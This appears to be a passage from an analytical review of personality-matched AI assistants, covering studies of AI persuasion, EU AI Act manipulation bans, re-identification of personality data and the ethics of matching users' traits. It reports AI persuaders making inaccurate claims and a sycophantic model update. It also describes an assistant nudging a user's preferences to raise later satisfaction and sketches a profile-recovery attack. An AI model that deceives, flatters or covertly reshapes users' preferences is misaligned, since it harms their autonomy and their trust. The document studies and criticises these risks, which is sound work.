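Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personalization far more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the AI shifted it by 9.4 points, averaged across the versions tested.

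The researchers personalized the AI in three ways. The simplest put the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, into the prompt. The other two trained a model on such data, or trained a second model to select the most persuasive reply, and added nine facts such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalization raised the effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. Other changes did more:

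| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

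Personalization therefore accounted for about a twentieth of the average effect. The data should have suited political persuasion well, because knowing a person's own reasons for a view is more useful for changing it than knowing how extraverted they are. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test personality inventories, so a trait profile could in principle do better, but nothing in these results suggests that it would.

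The methods that worked best carried a different risk, inaccuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. An AI that knows nothing about a person can still deceive them with false claims, which meets the definition of manipulation if the deception is deliberate.

### AI against expert persuaders

More recent models persuade better than experts, apparently without any profile of the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to provide information, and the article doesn't mention giving them any data about the listener.

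On UK policy questions, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further on a 0–100 scale than ordinary people did. It moved them 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

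The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

They also tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners, including psychological ones, changed the AI's lead over humans. Only the listener's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue reliably did. This finding is about which listeners give AI a larger lead, so it doesn't rule out that tailoring would help. But it gives a persuader little reason to collect trait profiles to find promising targets.

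When participants answered the policy questions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months. But these were single conversations with strangers. An assistant that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments as their effect faded.

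### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so their effects can't be put on one scale. The table shows only what tailoring added, where a study measured it.

| Study | What the persuader knew | Format | Compared with | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Traits guessed from Facebook likes | One ad | Mismatched or untailored ad | Up to 50% more purchases, not properly randomized |
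| Matz and colleagues, 2024, last study | One trait from an inventory | One ad | Generic ad | $117 more for Rome, no reliable effect for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreement about 49% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine other facts | Nine-minute conversation | The same AI without the data | 0.43 points out of 100 |
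| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No data mentioned | 14-minute conversation | Human persuaders | Not tested |

Part of the difference comes from what the matched ads were compared with. Most of the 2024 ad studies compared them with mismatched ads. If mismatched ads do somewhat worse than generic ones, the measured effect includes that loss as well as the gain from matching. This exaggerates what a seller would gain in practice, because the seller would normally run a generic ad instead.

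The format probably matters more. An advertiser who shows Ruth one short ad has to guess what she cares about, and a profile improves the guess. In a conversation, she can tell the AI herself. The AI can also make 37 claims without needing to know in advance which one will succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may work partly by raising the chance that one of them appeals to the person.

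This could also explain why personal data seemed to help GPT-4 in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. This explanation is a guess, because no study has varied both reply length and personal data. Differences between models are another possible cause. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between model families, but it had only three to five results for each.

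Tailoring also affects opinions and purchases differently. Matz and colleagues' tailored ads raised people's ratings of the ad more than the amount they said they would pay for the phone. But an opinion that shifts during a chat can shift back over the following months, whereas someone who buys a holiday during the chat has already spent the money. The fading effects in the political studies are therefore less reassuring for a shopping assistant.

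### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans could apply to trait profiles. Both took effect on 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

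1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use a manipulative technique. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the company need not intend the harm, and the harm can build up over time. The recitals add that common, lawful advertising practices are not in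 themselves manipulative.

Suppose an online shop fits its assistant to each customer's trait profile. With Ruth, the assistant is brisk, sorts suitcases by number of compartments and recommends one that costs €40 more than she planned to spend. Neither ban applies, because the information is true and an extra €40 is not significant harm. Mirroring her manner would not change this unless the assistant did it to deceive her, for example by claiming to travel with the same suitcase.

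Suppose an assistant falsely tells a customer high in neuroticism that burglaries have doubled in his street and that only one alarm is left, and he signs a contract for €60 a month. The deception impairs his decision, and he probably wouldn't have signed without it. A contract he can afford and cancel might not count as sufficient harm, but a series of such purchases that put him in debt could. Even if the harm is insufficient, ordinary consumer law still prohibits the lies.

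The second ban wouldn't protect him just for being anxious, because personality isn't on its list. A diagnosed anxiety disorder might count as a disability, depending on how severe and lasting it is. The ban fits better if the assistant finds out that a customer is behind on rent and steers her to expensive credit. Her vulnerability would be her economic situation, which the shop would learn from her payment history, not a trait profile.

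Proving the third condition of the manipulation ban would be difficult. If the 2017 figure of 50% more purchases were fully causal, a third of the people who bought after seeing a matched ad would not have bought otherwise, but nobody could tell which third. An authority might be able to rely on the effect on customers as a group, because the ban also covers groups of people. To show that effect, it would need the company's own experiments comparing customers who got the fitted assistant with those who got a standard one.

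## Privacy of personality data and the rules that cover it

An assistant can adapt to Ruth's personality only if a company or a device holds her answers, or data computed from them. Whoever holds the data could also use it against her, so it matters how much the data reveals, how easily someone could trace it to her, and what the law requires.

### What the answers reveal

A completed IPIP-NEO-120 questionnaire records a person's mood, anxiety and self-control through statements such as "Often feel blue", "Panic easily" and "Go on binges". It also records their political leanings. The 300-statement version adds "Believe in one true religion", and the Short Dark Triad covers casual sex and trouble with the law.

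Trait scores leave out these details but can still reveal something about a person's health. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 175 studies, Roman Kotov and colleagues found that people with anxiety, depressive or substance-use disorders scored on average 1.65 standard deviations higher on neuroticism than people without them. If one person in ten has such a disorder and scores are equally spread in both groups, someone who scores at the average for people without a disorder has about a 3% chance of having one. Someone two standard deviations above that average has about a 44% chance. An insurer would find this estimate useful, even though it is far from a diagnosis.

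Scores reveal much less about politics. Chris Sibley and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis found a correlation of −.18 between openness and conservatism, so a person one standard deviation above average in openness has about a 57% chance of being in the more liberal half of the population. A developer who keeps the five scores and deletes the answers therefore removes most of the political information but little of the health information.

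Leaked scores also stay useful for a long time, because nobody can change their personality like a password.

### Why 120 answers work like a fingerprint

With five options for each of 120 statements, there are 5¹²⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 10⁸⁴. People don't answer at random, so a more careful estimate uses the chance that two strangers give the same answer to a statement. That chance would be 20% if answers were evenly spread. If it is 30%, to allow for some answers being more popular, and the answers are independent, the expected number of other people who match someone on *n* answers is the number of other people × 0.3ⁿ.

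| Answers known | Expected matches among PAPI's other 307,312 people | Expected matches among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 747 | 20 million |
| 10 | 2 | 48,000 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 118 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.3 |

Answers to related statements are correlated. Two tidy people will tend to agree on all four orderliness statements, so the number of people with identical answers falls more slowly as statements are added than it would if answers were independent. But with 120 statements, almost everyone's answers are still unique, apart from those of careless people who tick the same box throughout. Even if strangers agreed on 70% of statements, the chance of agreeing on all 120 would be about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸.

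Zhu and colleagues say that the surveys behind PAPI were anonymous and collected no "traceable" data. But they also report the respondents' age, sex and country, which narrow down who the respondents could be, even without their answers.

A record can be unique without revealing whose it is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats uniqueness and identification separately in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if they pass three tests, which the law firm Lewis Silkin paraphrases in *Schrödinger's data* (2026): no unique combination of attributes belongs to one individual, nobody can link the records to other data about the same person, and nobody can deduce specific and meaningful personal information about individuals. PAPI's Big Five records almost certainly fail the first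 test, but under the draft that only calls for further analysis of whether someone could realistically single out the person. For data released to the public, the analysis has to consider everyone who may get access.

To put a name to a PAPI record, someone would need a second, named copy of the answers, such as a results file that the volunteer saved. The volunteer's answers from a new sitting might also be enough. If the volunteer gave the same answer to 60 of the 120 statements, another person's record would match the new answers on 36 statements on average, and only about one of the 307,312 other records would reach 60 by chance. This is a best case for the attacker, because people with similar personalities would match more often and answers drift over the years. Even so, adding age, sex and country would shorten the list of candidates considerably. PAPI is therefore fairly safe from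 a casual reader, but less safe from a company that gives the same inventory to its own users. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*, the EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster.

### Traits inferred from chats

A company may not need a questionnaire to learn a user's traits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text, and that anonymizing the text didn't prevent this. They also warned of chatbots that draw out personal information with harmless-looking questions.

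Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested whether Big Five traits can be inferred from chatbot conversations. They compared a GPT-4 chatbot that steered the conversation towards personality with one that acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. For each chatbot, the table converts the average correlation between inferred and real scores into the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the average, assuming scores are normally distributed. The first row uses the reliability of a questionnaire with 24 statements per trait.

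| Source of the trait score | Correlation | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| A second, equally good questionnaire | .86 | 83% |
| Chatbot that draws out personality | .44 | 65% |
| Ordinary assistant | .12 | 54% |

The ordinary assistant did barely better than chance. But people found the probing chatbot just as natural and pleasant as one not designed to probe, so users may not notice that they are being assessed.

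A company can have months of a user's conversations rather than just one. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a classifier to sort each person into one of three levels per trait. It beat chance in several cases but not all. In their best example, accuracy for extraversion on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline, or about 48% correct if the baseline was one in three. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of "up to 60 percent", which is well above chance with three options. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, so a current model might do better.

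Inferring personality from conversation might also work less well than the headlines suggest. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used models to score speakers' traits from 555 interviews, compared those scores with the speakers' own questionnaires, and stresses the limits of such inference. In Zhu, Jin and Coifman's *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), the neuroticism and conscientiousness that GPT-4o models inferred varied with speakers' depressive symptoms. A program meant to measure personality may therefore pick up depression as well.

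Removing what users say about themselves doesn't keep that information private, at least for demographic facts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which users stated such facts and asked a Llama model to infer them from the rest. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

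Nobody has shown that trait inference goes wrong in the same way, but it could. Ruth knows when she fills in an inventory, and she can skip it or lie. If a model instead infers from her curt work messages that she is disagreeable, she may never learn of the mistake. The questionnaire is more accurate and more open, so it is a better way for her to share the same information. However, if she refuses to fill it in, the company still has her chats and could infer her traits from them.

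### What assistants keep about their users

Several ChatGPT features store information about the user or set the assistant's personality. Users can write custom instructions, a feature OpenAI introduced in 2023. ChatGPT also saves memories, which users can read and delete, and since April 2025 it has been able to draw on past conversations. Users can choose a preset personality from a menu. None of these features requires a personality test, though a user could paste the results of one into the custom instructions.

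An assistant's memory can still contain much of what a trait profile does. Jain and colleagues' models, for instance, could describe students' personalities from their chats with some accuracy. Ruth can delete a saved note that she prefers to be alone, but she would find it harder to delete a conclusion that the model draws again from old conversations each time. Chat logs are also shared more widely than users may expect. Zaman and Garimella list sharing with researchers, release in public datasets, disclosure under court orders and use in advertising.

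### Profiling and health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A trait profile attached to Ruth's account is personal data for the company that runs the assistant. So is a profile inferred from her chats, since it describes her characteristics.

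Inferring a user's traits by computer counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or health. A company may profile users if it has a valid legal basis and tells them about it. Users can ask for a copy of their profile and have errors corrected. An inferred trait would be hard to prove wrong, though a completed personality inventory would be good evidence. Stricter limits apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which would include refusing someone a loan because they seem careless but not giving the assistant a brisk tone.

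The GDPR bans processing special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories include political opinions, religious beliefs, health, and sex life (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). For an assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which a user doesn't give just by accepting general terms of service.

It is uncertain when a trait score becomes health data. The EU's Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact indirectly, and in 2024 that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. A very high neuroticism score also makes a disorder more probable, though less directly. On this reading, the most likely results are these:

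| What the company holds | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Extraversion score | Ordinary personal data |
| Answer about voting for conservative candidates | Political opinion |
| Answer about sex with near-strangers | Sex life |
| Neuroticism score that only sets the assistant's tone | Disputed |
| Neuroticism score that flags users as probably depressed | Health data |

A cautious company would treat all the raw answers as sensitive, because separating the harmless ones takes more effort than asking for explicit consent.

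The law may change under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the Commission's version, data would not be personal for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the individual. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), this position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an article on when pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name, count as personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* describes the Council's text as narrowing the definition. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a new article can narrow the law's reach in practice without changing the definition.

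None of this would exempt the company that runs Ruth's assistant, because it knows which account is hers. Another proposed article matters more. It would presume that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in processing personal data for AI, so they would not need consent. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems warns that this could make it lawful to personalize advertising without consent if a company uses AI to do it. The Council's position also includes an exception for sensitive data in AI systems, with added safeguards. These are negotiating positions, and Parliament had not adopted its own when the Council agreed its text.

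### The safeguards proposed with PAPI

Zhu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, three protections: separating personality profiles from identifying information, encrypting them, and letting users control which aspects of their personality the alignment may use.

Storing names separately from profiles can't make the profiles anonymous in a working assistant, because the program has to know whose profile to load. It helps if a thief steals the profiles without the list of names, but a person's full answers are distinctive enough that the thief could match them to any other copy with a name attached. Storing less would protect users better. Exact scores on five traits, each running from 24 to 120, allow 97⁵ or about 8.6 billion combinations, enough to make many people unique. If the company stores only "low", "medium" or "high" for each trait, there are 243 combinations, and a service with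 a million users would have about 4,100 people per combination on average. Peng and colleagues found that a short summary predicted people's answers about as well as the full record, so the loss in quality may be small.

Encryption protects profiles in storage and in transit. But the program has to decrypt a profile to use it, so encryption does not stop a company from misusing the profiles it holds. Such misuse is the main concern for the manipulation risks.

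Control over each trait is in principle the most useful of the three. Ruth could let the assistant use her conscientiousness but not her neuroticism. With prompting, the developer would leave out the lines about neuroticism. With PAS, the developer would have to refit the model without her answers to the neuroticism questions, which takes little compute. However, the control would do little if the assistant could still infer her anxiety from her messages, so it would have to cover inference as well.

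### Keeping the profile on the user's device

If Ruth's phone held both the profile and the model, the company would not need to see her answers or her chats. A compressed 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which recent phones and laptops can handle, but the strongest models run only in data centres. To use one, the phone would have to send her profile or steering vector with each request, and the company could copy it. As a compromise, the phone could turn the profile into a plain instruction, such as "give short, structured answers", and send that instead. This discloses much less, and it suits accommodation better than imitation, which needs the details of the profile.

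The vector PAS stores for a person is large enough to hold all their answers to a 120-item questionnaire, so its size does not make it safer to send than the answers. Zhu and colleagues write that its roughly 1,000 numbers represent a direction towards the person's preferences "rather than memorizing specific preferences". But 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits, and 120 answers contain only about 279 bits, even when they are spread evenly across the options.

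Anyone with the vector and its strength setting could add it to the same public Llama model and have the model fill in the inventory. Based on PAPI's scores, the model's answers would differ from the person's by about 0.9 points on average. This difference is the alignment error, so a method that fits people better also reveals more about them.

An attacker with a list of candidates could do better by training the small probes for each candidate and looking for the vector closest to the user's. PAS probably labels its texts with each user's own answers, in which case the vector depends almost entirely on those answers. The 240 texts are the same for everyone, so the attacker would need to record the model's activations only once. This attack is untested. It would fail if PAS used the same labels for every user, but then the vector would hardly personalize anything.

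Under the EDPB's draft, information relates to a person if someone uses it to treat that person in a particular way. That is a steering vector's only purpose, so Ruth's vector relates to her. If she asks the company to erase her profile, it should delete the vector along with her answers.

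## Why matching a user's traits differs from serving their interests

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's assistant guards her profile well and never uses it to sell her anything. It would still need a reason to think that an assistant like Ruth is good for Ruth. Zhu and colleagues treat this as nearly obvious, but their case rests on four claims that they don't set out:

1. Ruth's answers describe her.
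2. The description shows which assistant she wants.
3. Getting that assistant will satisfy her.
4. Being satisfied with it is good for her.

Each claim is true of some people and some traits, but the conclusion follows only when all four are true at once. If each claim held for 80% of users, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% of users (0.8⁴).

The claim that Ruth's answers describe her has the best support. Twenty-four statements measure a trait reliably, and acquaintances agree moderately with people's self-ratings. But an accurate description can mislead about what someone would choose in better circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws on the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Ruth gave "Prefer to be alone" a 5. She may enjoy solitude, or she may have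 stopped expecting invitations years ago, and the score would be the same. An assistant that helps her stay at home serves her interests only if she enjoys solitude.

### From a description to a wish

Some inventory statements are close to requests. Someone who agrees with "Like to tidy up" would probably prefer a tidy list to a rambling paragraph. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a conservative person, who may prefer cautious advice. There is also evidence that personalization in general improves performance. Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks. But LaMP uses examples of a user's own texts, so its results are weak evidence about matching traits.

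Other statements are closer to complaints. A person who rates "Panic easily" or "Often feel blue" as very accurate has reported something unpleasant and hasn't asked for more of it. Most neuroticism statements are like this, so a high neuroticism score is poor evidence of what the person wants from an assistant.

Many people also want a different trait profile. The psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed students for 16 weeks in two studies published in 2015. Students who wanted to become more extraverted, for instance, tended to rate themselves as somewhat more extraverted by the end. In 2021, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues published a larger trial in which 1,523 volunteers used a smartphone app with a chatbot coach for three months to change a trait of their choice. The most common goals were to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted.

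Volunteers who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher on it afterwards. Their friends and relatives noticed a smaller change (0.35), and didn't reliably notice any change when volunteers tried to reduce a trait. The volunteers had signed up to change, so they may have been more motivated than most people and keener to report success. The comparison group waited only one month before getting the app, which makes the later results less certain.

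People's wish to change matters more to the argument about matching than how much they changed. If a developer matches an assistant to the profile of someone who wants to be less anxious and better organized, the assistant will have the traits that person is trying to change. The developer can't learn this from the inventory, because it has no question about which scores the person would like to keep.

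### Six things an assistant could follow

"Alignment" can refer to several different aims, even when only one user is involved. Gabriel separates six, and the table applies each to Ruth's invitation to the industry dinner.

| The assistant follows | Meaning | What it might do about the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it | Write the refusal she asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Write a refusal that doesn't offend her colleague |
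| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Suggest declining, because she usually declines |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Point out that her future manager will be there |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Weigh her career, her friendships and her need for rest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Also consider that she had promised to come |

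Questionnaire answers most closely resemble revealed preferences, though they aren't the same thing. A statement such as "Avoid crowds" summarizes how someone has behaved, so the answers share the weaknesses of revealed preferences. Behaviour is informative only about situations a person has faced. If Ruth has never led a team, her past can't show whether she would like it.

Gabriel also gives three reasons why following revealed preferences can go wrong even when the system has read them correctly. People want things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others should live, and sometimes want to see others fail. They also adapt their preferences to deprivation, as Sen observed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, and gives the example of a person who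 clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

Relying on informed preferences avoids mistakes about facts and reasoning, but a well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. Gabriel therefore turns to interests. He argues that people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accept that it includes health, security, education, social relationships, self-worth and autonomy. That list doesn't settle what Ruth's assistant should recommend. The dinner might benefit her relationships, but her autonomy is a reason to leave the decision to her.

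Gabriel doesn't think serving someone's interests is enough either, because theft can be in a person's interest. He favours principles that let people make their own choices within limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others.

### Satisfaction and the user's good

The best defence of satisfaction as a goal is that people usually know more about their own lives than a software company does. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person's well-being is just the satisfaction of their desires. Gârbacea adds an argument from fairness: a model trained on pooled preferences serves people with common tastes, and it can be adapted to everyone else without making it worse for the majority.

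This defence is good enough for tone and length. If Ruth likes short replies, the company doesn't need a theory of well-being to give her them. The defence is weaker for advice, where a reply can please users and still leave them worse off. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Satisfaction is also weak evidence that users have the best assistant available. Gârbacea argues that users who have tried only ordinary models can't know how much better a personalized one would be, in response to developers who think ordinary models are good enough. Likewise, users who are satisfied with a matched assistant haven't compared it with one that plans around their traits.

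Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the most systematic case against aligning AI to preferences. They argue that people work out what they want in a given situation from their values and reasons, so a preference recorded in one setting may not carry over to another. When someone rates a chatbot's reply, they judge how well it did a particular job. Such ratings are a reasonable guide for an assistant that buys groceries or checks homework, where people can easily say how they weigh cost against quality, but a poor guide for one that accompanies someone for years.

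Preferences also change over the years as people learn, reflect, get used to their circumstances, or deliberately cultivate a taste, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as the same for everyone and fixed over time. Personality alignment allows for differences between people but still treats each person's preferences as fixed, at least when the developer gives one questionnaire and fits the model once.

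A change in what a user wants is easiest to handle when it comes from learning, because the assistant can then aim at what the user would want if they knew more. But if the assistant causes the change, it is unclear whether it should follow the user's current wishes or the ones they would come to have. Suppose Ruth's assistant could spend a year making it easy for her to stay in, or a year helping her go out more. The table gives invented satisfaction scores out of 10 for each approach, as judged by Ruth today and by Ruth after each of the two possible years.

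| Approach | Ruth today | Ruth after a year of staying in | Ruth after a year of going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her stay in | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Help her go out | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Whichever approach the assistant takes will change Ruth, and she will approve of it afterwards. An assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction at the end of the year would help her stay in, only because staying in would make her slightly easier to please, with a satisfaction score of 9 rather than 8. If the scores were reversed, it would nudge her to go out, against her present wishes and without asking her.

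Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider letting a person's past, present and future preferences all count, but there is no agreed way to weigh them. They also find no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Still, not every influence is suspect. Ruth would have little to complain about if the assistant told her what it was doing and she could stop it at any time.

### The job interview

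Zhu and colleagues give an example of how quickly matching can affect the substance of advice. A user has an interview next week for a software job, feels nervous and wants to know how to prepare. Like Ruth, this user is high in conscientiousness and low in extraversion. Zhu and colleagues print four replies, produced with different values of α, the steering strength in their method.

| α | Form of the reply | Advice on practising |
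|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | One short paragraph | Practise with a friend |
| 1 | One short paragraph | Practise alone or with a close friend |
| 4 (called optimal) | Nine numbered steps | Rehearse alone, then consider a mock interview with a trusted friend |
| 7 | Twelve steps, three of them with sub-steps | Hold several solo sessions and record them |

The reply at α = 4 is good advice because it lets the user start comfortably and still suggests the mock interview. The reply at α = 7 no longer suggests practising with a friend. An interview is a conversation with strangers, so someone who only practises alone skips the part that a reserved person is likely to find hardest. The user may well be happier with the α = 7 reply, since it is thorough and involves nothing awkward, yet be less prepared for the interview.

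Zhu and colleagues' only reservation about α = 7 is that so much detail could overwhelm most users, and they don't mention the missing friend. They call α = 4 optimal because it balances structure and brevity, but they report no measure of whether any of the four replies would help someone get the job. The twelve steps could also make a nervous person more nervous by giving them more to worry about getting wrong, such as a trial run of the journey, arriving thirty minutes early and sending a thank-you email within twelve hours.

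Steering may not fully explain the reply at α = 7, which opens its advice with "Given your profile". Steering alone gives the model no description of the user. It changes the model's own answers to the questionnaire, so it should make the adviser more reserved and orderly, but the adviser wouldn't necessarily know that the user is reserved too. The prompt may also have contained the user's profile, in which case the example shows accommodation at least as much as mirroring.

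Zhu and colleagues chose this one example to illustrate their method, so it can't show how often strong matching removes useful advice. It does show that the user wouldn't notice the loss, because the reply at α = 7 doesn't mention that practising with another person was an option.

### An anxious, a disorganized and a narcissistic user

Suppose Tom, who scores high on neuroticism, asks his assistant at midnight whether an email to his boss sounded rude. An assistant that mirrors his anxiety, which he never asked it to do, finds two phrases that might have caused offence and suggests an apology. This has some merit, since worriers do catch real problems, and Tom may distrust a breezy answer from an assistant that seems unable to imagine what could go wrong. But it also gives him two new things to worry about.

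A soothing assistant isn't necessarily better for Tom. Therapists who treat anxiety often discourage repeated requests for reassurance, because the relief fades and the person asks again. If Tom brings up the same email on the fourth night, the most useful reply may be a friendly suggestion to leave it alone until his boss answers. He would probably rate that reply lower than more comfort, so training on his ratings would teach the assistant not to give it.

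Maya is low in conscientiousness and has to file a tax return from a bag of loose receipts. A matched assistant would be relaxed about it and accept rough figures. But Maya would agree, if asked, that she needs correct figures before the deadline. The case for matching fails because a description of her traits doesn't establish what she wants.

Ruth's assistant would not suit Maya much better. A person who loses receipts will probably abandon a twelve-step plan after a few steps. Maya needs an assistant that keeps things in order for her and asks for one receipt at a time. This could partly explain why conscientious agents in Ju and Aral's experiment helped conscientious people more than they helped others, although the study didn't test this.

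The last case is a manager who scores high on narcissism and wants help with a report that presents his team's work as his own. His trait profile is accurate, he wants an assistant that admires him, and he would be delighted with the result. The report may even be good for him, if he gets promoted. It is still objectionable because it wrongs his team, whether or not he ends up without friends.

This is why Gabriel doesn't think serving a user's interests is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise hold that a good assistant respects people other than its user. It might talk an angry user out of doing harm, and might refuse when a user asks it to harm someone directly. Matching the assistant more closely to the manager's narcissism makes the manager's case worse, which is awkward for a developer.

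### Dependence and personal growth

Zhu and colleagues warn that long-term use of a matched assistant might foster psychological dependence and hinder personal growth, particularly in people with extreme trait scores. They cite no evidence for the claim, and nobody appears to have tested it with assistants fitted to a trait profile.

The closest evidence is about chatbots in general. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it more also reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

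Depending on an assistant isn't always bad. Maya may be right to rely on hers to remember the tax deadline for the rest of her life. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, offers a usable test, which is whether the person would endorse their reliance if they reflected on it. It also says the model should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can't tell from these statements of intent how much weight long-term well-being gets when it conflicts with user ratings.

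Matching doesn't obviously make dependence more likely. Eder and colleagues found that introverts trusted a reserved assistant less than an outgoing one, and that matching didn't change how many messages people sent. People may be less attached to an assistant like themselves.

The risk to growth is a different matter, because it doesn't require attachment. Gârbacea calls it value lock-in. If an assistant fits a person's current preferences too comfortably, they may lose the friction that would have led them to revise those preferences. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose people drift slowly towards the company they keep:

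*t*′ = *t* + *k*[(1 − *s*)(*f* − *t*) + *s*(*a* − *t*)]

Here *t* is the person's trait score now, *t*′ is their score a year later, and *f* is the average score of the people they talk to. The assistant's score is *a*, its share of the person's conversation is *s*, and *k* is the speed of the drift. In this example, Ruth's extraversion is 2.0 on a five-point scale, her colleagues average 3.2, and *k* is 0.1. The table shows how much her score changes over a year.

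| Ruth's conversations | Change in extraversion |
|---|---|
| Only with colleagues | +0.12 |
| 40% with an assistant that matches her exactly (2.0) | +0.07 |
| 40% with an assistant more reserved than she is (1.27) | +0.04 |

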